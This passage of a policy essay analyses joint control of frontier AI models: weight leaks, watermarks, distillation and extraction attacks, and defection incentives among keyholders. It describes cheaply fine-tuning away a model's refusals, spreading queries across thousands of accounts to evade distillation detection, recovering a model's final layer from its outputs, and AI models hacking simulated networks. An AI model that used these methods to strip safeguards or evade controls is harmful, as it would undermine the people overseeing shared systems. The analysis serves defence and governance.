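The closest precedent for a dispute between joint developers is the one over Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits researchers at the company Runway and at LMU Munich with leading the work, with support from Stability AI's team and others. Runway then posted version 1.5 on Hugging Face by itself. Stability AI called this a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to take the model down.

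In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote that the company didn't know what agreements the two companies had with each other, and asked both to explain themselves in public. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request. Runway eventually deleted its page, but by then other people had the file, and ZXC172 uploaded it again in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*.

The stakes were low, since Stability AI had itself been planning to release Stable Diffusion publicly. But a dispute over a more dangerous model would probably follow the same order, with one partner publishing the weights, the others objecting, and people downloading the file while the website's operators work out who owns what.

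### What a copy still lacks

Running a stolen model takes far fewer computers than training it did. A single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could hold the trillion-weight model, because the chips have well over a terabyte of memory between them. That is enough for a small group of users. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to automate research, would still take a large data centre.

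The thief also needs engineers to get the model running and has to replace the software around it, such as search tools and programs that let the model work on long tasks. The copy runs without the developer's filters, which helps anyone planning to misuse it. The developer can train a successor, while the thief has to improve the copy without the original training data and code.

These gaps protect keyholders much better against a criminal gang than against one another. A state in a consortium probably has its own data centres and engineers, and may have helped write the surrounding software. If it secretly copied the weights, it would lack little except future versions.

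### Redirecting a copy

Whoever has the weights can also fine-tune them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that people can change a downloaded model's behaviour with minimal cost and effort. They add that even well-meaning users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident, and that standard tests often miss the damage. *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, published by their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, notes that Hugging Face already has thousands of versions of advanced models from which users have deliberately removed the safeguards. The number of these versions suggests that removing safeguards doesn't take rare skill.

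Neither publication gives a price, but a rough calculation shows why it is low. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on a million tokens, the length of several novels, would take 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. A chip that does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second would need an hour and 40 minutes. The model needs several chips to fit in memory, and real runs are less efficient, but an original training run of 10²⁶ operations would still be about 17 million times larger.

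Fine-tuning on this scale is better at changing what a model is willing to do than at teaching it difficult new skills. That is enough to undermine joint control, because one person with a copy could remove in an afternoon many of the refusals that the keyholders may have spent months agreeing on.

### After a leak

Most responses to a leak help establish who was responsible. Only one response in the table could directly stop the leaked copy from running.

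| Response | Can it stop use of the copy? | Can it show who is to blame? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold watermark | No | It links the model to the group, but not to one member |
| Watermark with time and place | No | It narrows the list of suspects |
| Takedown request | Only on that website | No |
| Legal penalties | Only by deterring people | Courts need other evidence |
| Chips that refuse unapproved models | Yes, on chips with the control | No |

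*Collaborative Threshold Watermarking* (Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas, 2026) presents a watermark for models that several organisations train together. The watermark is a secret pattern with one random number for every weight. During training, the participants push all the weights very slightly in the direction of the pattern. To test a suspect model, they measure how closely its weights line up with the pattern. The cut-off is strict enough that only about 3 in 100,000 unrelated models would exceed it by chance.

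Anyone who knew the whole pattern could try to subtract it, so each participant gets only a Shamir share. Each participant calculates a partial score from its share, and enough partial scores combine into the full score without anyone assembling the pattern. If five hospitals set the threshold at three, no single hospital could remove the watermark or claim the model as its own. In the main version, a trusted dealer creates the pattern and then deletes it, but the participants can also generate it without a dealer.

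The watermark was still detectable with 128 participants. It survived when attackers deleted up to 90% of the weights or fine-tuned the model with up to a fifth of the training data. However, Bakr and colleagues tested small image classifiers and assumed that everyone followed the rules during training. The test requires the suspect model's weights, so it can't identify a copy that somebody runs in secret. With a threshold of three out of five, any three participants could prevent the test by refusing to take part, and one of them might be the leaker.

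Tracing the leaker requires a different mark in each copy. Brown and colleagues hid a short code in one layer of a model to record when and where that copy was made. Adding the code took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after ordinary fine-tuning. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. Investigators could compare the recorded time and place with access logs, provided the suspect doesn't control the logs.

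The law can punish someone for leaking weights more easily than it can recover them. An employee who leaks weights might go to prison, but a government is unlikely to hand over an official who acted on its orders. Licences are weaker still, and Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. The other keyholders' best sanction against a state that copies the weights may be to deny it access to future models, which works only if those models are much better than the copy it already has.

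Penalties may do more good before a leak than after one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), outlines a system in which the US government would inspect developers of high-risk models and require them to report incidents. Developers with poor security would face rising fines, and the government could suspend their operations. A consortium could apply the same rules to whichever member hosts the weights.

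Chips with guarantee processors could refuse to run a leaked model, but only if they were limited to models on an approved list. A list of banned hashes would be useless, because a thief could change one weight and so change the hash. An approved list would burden everyone who builds their own models, so the rule would probably exempt small models. Since one server can hold the leaked model, almost every capable server in the world would need this control to keep the model from running.

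## Rebuilding the model by distillation or retraining

A keyholder may be able to build a model with similar abilities without seeing the weights or taking a file from a protected machine. One way is distillation, training a new model on the jointly held model's answers. Another is parameter extraction, calculating actual weights from those answers. A keyholder with enough computers can also train its own model from scratch.

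### How distillation works

Distillation uses a teacher, the model whose abilities somebody wants, and a student, the model that will learn them. The student's trainer sends the teacher many questions, saves the answers, and adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to write the same answers. For each word, training tries to reduce

loss = −Σ p(w) × ln q(w),

where p(w) is the probability the teacher gives to w as the next word, q(w) is the student's probability, and the sum covers every possible word.

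Suppose the text so far is "The doctor recommended". The teacher gives "rest" a probability of 70%, "surgery" 20% and "aspirin" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.99. It falls to its minimum of 0.80 when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

AI companies usually sell the text without the probabilities. The trainer then sets p to 1 for the word the teacher wrote and 0 for every other word. The student learns less from each answer, but it can still learn a lot.

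A student model doesn't reliably learn its teacher's restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models that others distil from it. If one of five states sharing a model privately trained a student from it, the other four would have no control over what the student refuses to do.

### How much a student learns

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason through problems step by step. The company also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of which R1 had written. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on only 1,000 examples from a Google model. The table gives scores on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest. The student models in the table, meaning those trained on another model's examples, are all versions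 of Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba publishes.

| Teacher | Student's size | Examples | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, 671 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights | 800,000 | 29% | 80% |
| R1, 671 billion weights | 7 billion weights | 800,000 | 56% | 80% |
| R1, 671 billion weights | 32 billion weights | 800,000 | 73% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, size unpublished | 32 billion weights | 1,000 | 57% | 60% |

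The student in the last row scored 27% before this training, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $21. The result is slightly less impressive than it looks, because Muennighoff and colleagues collected Gemini's answers to 59,000 questions and then chose the best 1,000. They also made the student reason for longer during the test, and without that it scored 50%.

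Access to the teacher's probabilities makes distillation more efficient. Alibaba compared two ways of improving a model with 8 billion weights in its Qwen3 technical report (2025). Reinforcement learning took 17,920 chip-hours and brought the model to 68% on the same contest. Distillation using a larger model's probabilities took 1,800 chip-hours and brought it to 74%.

These experiments tested mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and the gap may be wider elsewhere. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's outputs copied its confident style well enough to impress human raters, but gained little on tasks that their training examples didn't cover. Those models were weaker than the students available now, so the result probably understates what distillation can currently do.

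Another reason distillation takes little compute is that someone else has already done most of the student's training. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model with 32 billion weights, that takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10²⁰, less than 1/4,000 as much. A keyholder without a strong model to start from would have to download or train one.

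### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began raising concerns about DeepSeek privately soon after R1 appeared, according to Taipei Times (2026). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers told their paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, which include text written by AI. In a statement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of this training. DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the paper, so outsiders can't check these claims.

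In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. It also said users of accounts associated with those employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

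Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on distillation attacks, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), in a letter to lawmakers about Alibaba that Lawfare described, and in the company's September report on misuse.

| Accused company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
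| Moonshot AI | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | Over 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
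| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | – |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals can't simply be added. The counts also include exchanges that may never have been used for training. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers its answers, and saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Most of the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period were for cleaning data Zhipu had already collected. Even so, a small fraction of these totals would exceed the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment.

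Other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Lawfare, Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Mahmood (2026) told a House hearing that xAI had also accused Chinese companies. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract model reasoning that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI linked parts of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link.

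The US government supports the developers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) covered a White House accusation in April. In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one mistake. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. R1 came out in January 2025, months before GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 existed. DeepSeek might have used those two for later models, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong.

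The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026) when their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, appeared. The article quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

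China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless. It described distillation as a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports but credited China's progress to its own science and technology, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

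Distillation works, and both American and Chinese developers use it. Chinese companies very likely collected answers from American models on a large scale. Several developers independently report this, and Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But these developers hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse. Nobody has established how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about China's AI sector as a whole.

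### Calculating weights from answers

Distillation produces a new model that behaves like the original, whereas parameter extraction recovers some of the original weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted some of the weights of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries.

Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of the language model ada. This layer turns the model's internal state, a list of 1,024 numbers, into a score for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens. Because all the scores are calculated from so few numbers, an attacker who makes enough queries can work out the length of the list and then the layer itself, except for an unknown change of coordinates. They also found the length of the list for the much larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost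 under $2,000.

The final layer is only a small part of a large model. Ada's has about 51 million weights, roughly 15% of the total if outside estimates of ada's size are right. But in a trillion-weight model with a state of 16,384 numbers and 128,000 possible tokens, the final layer would have about 2.1 billion weights, or 0.2% of the total, and a thief who copied it would still have to train the rest.

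OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. Cryptographers have since recovered every weight of some much simpler networks. In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024), Canales-Martínez, Shamir and colleagues extracted an image classifier with about 1.2 million weights. Their method needs precise numerical outputs and a simple kind of network. No public result comes close to extracting a whole frontier model, so for now a keyholder has more reason to worry about distillation.

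### Training a rival from scratch

Unlike distillation and extraction, independent training doesn't require access to the joint model's answers, and it gets cheaper as researchers find methods that need less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold fall each year. Plausible halving times ranged from five to 14 months.

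Suppose a training run costs $900 million today and the computing needed for the same capability falls to a third each year. At constant chip prices, that capability would cost $300 million after one year and $100 million after two. The table shows how many years the cost would take to fall to each of three budgets, at rates of decline that roughly span the estimate.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Years until $100 million | Years until $10 million | Years until $1 million |
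|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.2 | 6.5 | 9.8 |
| Threefold | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Fivefold | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |

Cheaper chips would shorten these times. AI that speeds up AI research would too, and Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it expected this. But leading companies keep many of their best methods secret, so an outsider may have to rediscover them. The estimate measures how well models predict text, and may not apply to the later training that teaches them to reason and write code.

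A state that can already afford $900 million doesn't have to wait for the price to fall, but it still needs chips, engineers and know-how. The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long those take to acquire. That lag was less than a year in 2025, and Epoch AI estimated the average that October at about three months.

The lag may understate how long independent training takes. If open-weight developers have relied heavily on distillation, they would fall further behind without it. Anthropic says their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion and hasn't published a measurement to support it, but distillation could plausibly have shortened the lag.

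### Defences and lost use

The surest defence against distillation is to let fewer people use the model. Anthropic reported that all the distillation campaigns it had found targeted publicly available models, and that it had seen no attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the public. But restricting access also denies everyone else the model's benefits. A model that discovers drugs, for example, does little good if only a few laboratories can use it.

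Under joint control, the keyholders may be the most dangerous users, because they have permission to ask questions. The weekly limit of 100,000 requests suggested earlier for an enclave would not stop them from distilling the model. Muennighoff and colleagues' 59,000 questions would fit within one week, and collecting 800,000 examples would take eight weeks. The same limit would be a nuisance for honest users, since a hospital network with 10,000 doctors could ask only ten questions per doctor each week.

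Developers also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Claude, for example, now shows a summary instead. Hiding the reasoning makes the answers less useful to a distiller, but honest users then have more trouble finding mistakes, and outside researchers have more trouble studying how the model works. The defence is also incomplete, since OpenAI and Anthropic both report that people have found ways to extract hidden reasoning.

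Bulk querying is difficult to detect when the queries come from thousands of accounts. The 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's letter about Alibaba average about 26 per account per day, and a busy programmer could easily send that many. Developers therefore look for many accounts that share payment details, are active at similar times or ask similar questions.

Systems that detect distillation will inevitably flag some innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and a detector catches 95% of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones. This is a good reason to be wary of the American agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, because an honest customer whose account was flagged would get worse answers without knowing it. Asking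 for identification is fairer, though it excludes people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Chip controls work much better against independent training than against distillation. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would block a frontier training run, but the distillation run estimated above was over 100,000 times smaller. Anthropic argues that restricting chips also limits distillation, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. That argument is reasonable for a company building its own frontier model, but not for someone adding a few skills to a downloaded model. Chip controls also burden everyone who needs a large number of chips, including people with no interest in the joint model.

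### The time that joint control buys

Keys on one model delay others from matching it, and the length of the delay depends on who is trying. A keyholder with permission to query the model could distil some of its abilities within weeks. A rich rival without access would probably need between a few months and a year or two, depending on its chips and on how much of today's followers' progress came from distillation. A group with $10 million would need about four years at the threefold rate, but it could probably download a comparable published model sooner.

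Control over chips can block retraining directly, but only if the keyholders keep lowering the limit on training compute as training methods improve. If a capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year, it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, so the limit would have to fall ninefold to keep blocking it.

Even a few months can be valuable if people use them well. Suppose a new model can find security flaws in the software that hospitals and power stations run, and its keyholders let only the software's makers use it. If the makers repair a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, about half will be left after three months and about a quarter after six. Attackers who then acquire a similar model will have far fewer flaws to exploit. Governments could use the same months to prepare for other kinds of misuse, or to negotiate.

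The keyholders can also repeat the delay by putting each new model under joint control. Rivals would keep acquiring older abilities but stay some months behind on the newest and least understood ones. That lag could matter a great deal during the years it would take to build controls into most AI chips.

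## Joint control when one keyholder pulls ahead

Rivals who are only a few months behind can still bargain with the leader. If one keyholder's lead keeps growing, it may become decisive, meaning the leader could override the other keyholders.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states sometimes fight anyway. One answer is that states can't make binding promises, because no court can force them to keep their word. A state that expects to grow stronger therefore can't easily commit to not demanding more later.

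Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when such a shift leads to war. Suppose state A would have a 70% chance of winning a war against state B today, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the total to A. Next year B's chance of winning will rise from 30% to 60%. B could then get 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% by fighting and won't settle for less, so A can expect at most 52%. If A cares mainly about the long run, it does better to attack now.

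Both would gain if B could bind itself to leave A with 65% forever. B would gladly promise this today, because a war today would be worth only 24% to it, but next year it would have every reason to break the promise. When both states are patient, A prefers war if

Δ × (1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning and d is the share that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, which is more than 0.2.

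*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to a state that is about to build superintelligence and argues that its rivals might well attack first. Joint control would give those rivals an alternative to attacking only if the keys still restrained the leading state later.

### A promise to leave questions open

Suppose a government with a small lead in AI promises not to decide by itself what sort of future humanity should have. The government may be sincere, but it gives up little by promising this today, because it couldn't impose an answer anyway. Ten years later it might be able to, and keeping the promise would then mean giving up a great deal.

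By then, different people may be in office, or the same people may have become convinced, perhaps with the help of AI advisers, that they have found the right answer and that further debate is a waste of time. Outsiders would struggle to tell an honest change of mind from a grab for power, and either would shut them out of the decision.

Powell argues that a state that is growing stronger can credibly promise others only what it couldn't later take by force. A keyholder that is pulling ahead and wants the others to believe its promises should therefore give them a veto early, in a form that is hard to take back.

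Even then, the promise is harder to police than a border. A government could adjust the AI tutors in schools a little each year to favour its own idea of a good society. Each change might look like routine maintenance, and the others might find no single act they could call a violation.

### How a keyholder gets ahead

Cheating is only one way to build a lead.

| Source of the lead | Example | Does it break the agreement? | What could limit it |
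|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Running the joint model as a research assistant on more computers than anyone else has | No | Limits on total computing, or sharing the results |
| Work outside the scheme | Training a separate model that the agreement doesn't cover | No | Wider coverage |
| Secret violation | Training in a hidden data centre, or on chips with broken controls | Yes | Inspection and retaliation |

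A keyholder that pulls ahead through permitted use may be the hardest to deal with. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) points out that limits on training don't stop a state with more computers from running more AI researchers. Those researchers could find better methods, which would make the next AI researchers better still. The other keyholders would fall behind with no breach to punish. Work outside the scheme can have the same effect, much as the United States kept thousands of warheads that Britain's Thor keys didn't cover.

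### Faster progress at Anthropic

Some evidence now suggests that AI is speeding up AI research. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

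METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that an index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The report discloses that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

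Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must be multiplying researchers' work by much more than two. Progress also depends on computing power, both for training and for testing researchers' ideas. On simple assumptions about both, doubling overall progress takes four to nine times as much research labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI currently multiplies researchers' work by about ten. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

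Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI and more of it to growth in the computing that Anthropic uses for research. If that is right, joint control is more likely to work, because keyholders can limit computing more easily than ideas.

If one developer improved at twice a rival's pace for a year, it would gain a lead equal to a year of the rival's progress. At 1.3 times the pace, it would gain under four months, and at three times, two years. But METR's estimate compares Anthropic with Anthropic's own past, so it doesn't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI or Google, which may be speeding up too.

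### When breaking an agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when states would keep an agreement on AI. In the model, two blocs have agreed to limits, and either could secretly break them to get a head start. Once the other bloc noticed, it would abandon the limits too, and both would race.

Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. Cooperation holds if

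U × (1 − p) × w < 1,

where U is the value of winning, p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the first defector's chance of winning.

With U = 1.5 and p = 0.1, which Aarne and Petrie consider reasonable, cooperation holds as long as w is below 0.74. With U = 2 and the same p, w would have to stay below 0.56. That leaves little room for a head start, since each bloc already has a 0.5 chance of winning an even race.

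If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, even certain victory isn't worth the gamble. With w set to 1 in the formula, this happens when p > 1 − 1/U. Aarne and Petrie print the condition as p > 1/U, which doesn't follow from their formula and is presumably a slip.

| Value of winning (U) | Cooperation holds below this w, if p = 0.1 | Cooperation holds for every w above this p | The same limit as printed |
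|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The error is harmless for cautious states, because the printed limit is stricter than necessary when U is below 2, but it can make an unstable agreement between ambitious states look safe. With U = 4 and a 30% risk of catastrophe, a bloc would gain by defecting at any w above 0.36, so both blocs would rather race even from an equal start. Under the printed condition, the agreement would wrongly count as safe whatever the head start.

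### Testing the assumptions

Aarne and Petrie base their 10% figure for p partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. They use a higher figure because the survey allowed for international cooperation and probably left out lesser disasters, such as a war between great powers. Their value for U is a compromise between that of a state that only wants to keep what it has, which would put U near 1, and that of a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their size, which might put it between 2 and 10.

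These are reasonable guesses, but the decision depends on what a few leaders believe. A president who thought the dangers were exaggerated and expected to rule the world after winning might put p near zero and U far above 2.

Treating defeat as no better than extinction also makes cooperation look safer than it is. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would rather lose to other people than have AI destroy them. The limit on w would fall from 0.74 to 0.68 if losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, and to 0.61 if it were worth 0.5.

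The formula also assumes that each bloc trusts the other to keep the agreement. Suppose instead that they must choose simultaneously whether to defect, and that each has an equal chance of winning the race if both do. With w = 0.7, just inside the limit, a bloc should defect if it thinks the other is more than 17% likely to. With w = 0.55, that threshold rises to 79%. Reducing the advantage of a head start therefore lets an agreement withstand much more suspicion.

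A more serious problem is that p stays fixed. A bloc that was far ahead could slow down and take more care, so a lead can both raise w and lower p. With U = 1.5 and p = 0.4, defecting is never worthwhile. But if a large lead raised w to 0.95 and cut p to 0.1, defecting would be worth 1.28. This effect matters a great deal when one keyholder is already pulling ahead. Aarne and Petrie recognise it but don't think it matters much in the cases that interest them most.

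The weaker bloc could offer concessions to keep the leader in the agreement. With U = 1.5, p = 0.1 and w = 0.9, racing is worth 1.22 to the leader and only 0.14 to the weaker bloc, so both would prefer an agreement worth 1.3 to the leader and 0.7 to the weaker bloc. But the commitment problem remains, because the leader could demand further concessions as its lead grew.

### Chip rules that bind only the honest states

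Aarne and Petrie think chips that enforce rules could make an agreement less stable, even though such chips sound safer than ones that only report their activity.

Suppose five states have chips that refuse forbidden training runs, and any change to the rules needs all five signatures. One state finds a flaw in the chips' software and uses it to remove the restrictions on its own chips. The others discover this a month later and want to loosen the rules to keep up, but the cheating state withholds its signature. They would then have to break the restrictions on their own chips, which might take six months and leave the cheating state with a seven-month lead. If updates expire, the honest states' chips might also lock while the cheating state's chips keep running.

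Under a verification agreement, the other parties could respond as soon as they noticed the cheating, because nothing in their chips would stop them. The cheater's lead would be little more than the month it took them to find out. In the model, verification keeps w closer to 0.5.

The others' unrestricted chips also make a breakdown more dangerous, because everyone could start forbidden work at once. That might discourage cheating by raising p, but it would be disastrous if somebody cheated anyway. Enforcement would be better if a few hours of forbidden work could bring a decisive lead, since nobody could respond in time. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought such a quick lead wasn't particularly plausible.

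A charter could let four of the five states sign an emergency release from the rules after finding that the fifth had broken them. But four states that wanted to escape the rules could falsely accuse the fifth. An independent inspector would make this harder, but would also give a cheating state an obvious person to bribe or threaten.

### Equal power or secure borders

States that fear falling behind could ask for a balance-of-power guarantee, under which no state gets far ahead of the others in AI. Or they could accept a sovereignty guarantee, under which one state could get ahead but would promise not to threaten the others' security, and in particular not to undermine their nuclear deterrents.

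Aarne and Petrie discuss several ways to keep power balanced. States could limit the computing power used for each training run, or the total in their data centres. They could share leading models, give one another vetoes, or do all frontier research in one joint project. They could also limit how capable models become, but that would require tests that developers can't cheat, and a state with more computers could still use the same model more widely. Under all of these options, the leader would have to give up or share a large advantage.

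A sovereignty guarantee requires less of the leader, which could keep most of the benefits of its AI, but it is harder to check. States can write treaties about weapons they already know about, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for missile defences in 1972, though the United States left that treaty in 2002. To rule out weapons that nobody has thought of yet, inspectors would have to watch the leader's entire research effort. If such a weapon appeared, the other states might by then be too far behind to do much about it.

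Leading states would prefer to offer sovereignty guarantees, but lagging states have good reason to insist on a balance of power while they are still strong enough to bargain. A balance of power is also much better than sovereignty guarantees for keeping questions of value open, because a country with secure borders might still have no say in the values that the leader builds into AI systems used worldwide.

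### AI attacks on the keys

A keyholder with the best AI could also use it to attack the other keyholders' computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

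In AISI's hardened cyber range, AI models had to recover a scrambled version of an administrator's password. Nobody had planted a route into the network, so the models did their own security research and built or repaired their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, there were no human or AI defenders, and a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start. A password on an office network is also an easier target than a key inside a dedicated security device, especially one that is offline.

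But an attacker might not need to extract the key. Someone who controlled a keyholder's network could change what the signers saw, as the Bybit thieves did. The table shows what happens to a 3-of-5 threshold as attacks on individual keyholders become more likely to succeed, assuming the keyholders' risks are independent.

| Chance of compromising each keyholder | Chance of compromising at least three of five |
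|---|---|
| 10% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 94% |

Suppose any three of five keyholders can authorize an action, and an attacker has the same independent chance of compromising each of them. If that chance is above 50%, the three-key threshold gives less protection than a single keyholder would. At 80%, the attacker has a 94% chance of obtaining at least three keys. Requiring all five keys would cut that risk to 33%, but any one keyholder could then block authorization. A flaw in software that all five used would increase the risk, because an attacker could exploit it to compromise them all.

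The jump from a model that always failed to models that always succeeded suggests that a keyholder's defences could become inadequate between two yearly security reviews. Whoever gets a new model first can use it to look for weaknesses in the other keyholders' systems before those keyholders can. All keyholders should therefore get new models for defensive testing at the same time. They should also keep their signing keys offline and meet in person to approve the most important decisions.

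### Keeping the other keyholders' consent necessary

Joint control is more likely to last if no state can make frontier chips alone. Aarne and Petrie observe that no state has a complete domestic supply chain today, and suggest that states could deliberately keep production dispersed. A state that broke the agreement would then struggle to replace or add chips. The effect would be slow, however, because its existing chips would keep running for years, and it could stockpile more before defecting.

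The other keyholders also need to notice a lead early, which is difficult even with good access. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and still couldn't rule out a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Outsiders see much less. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic kept internal.

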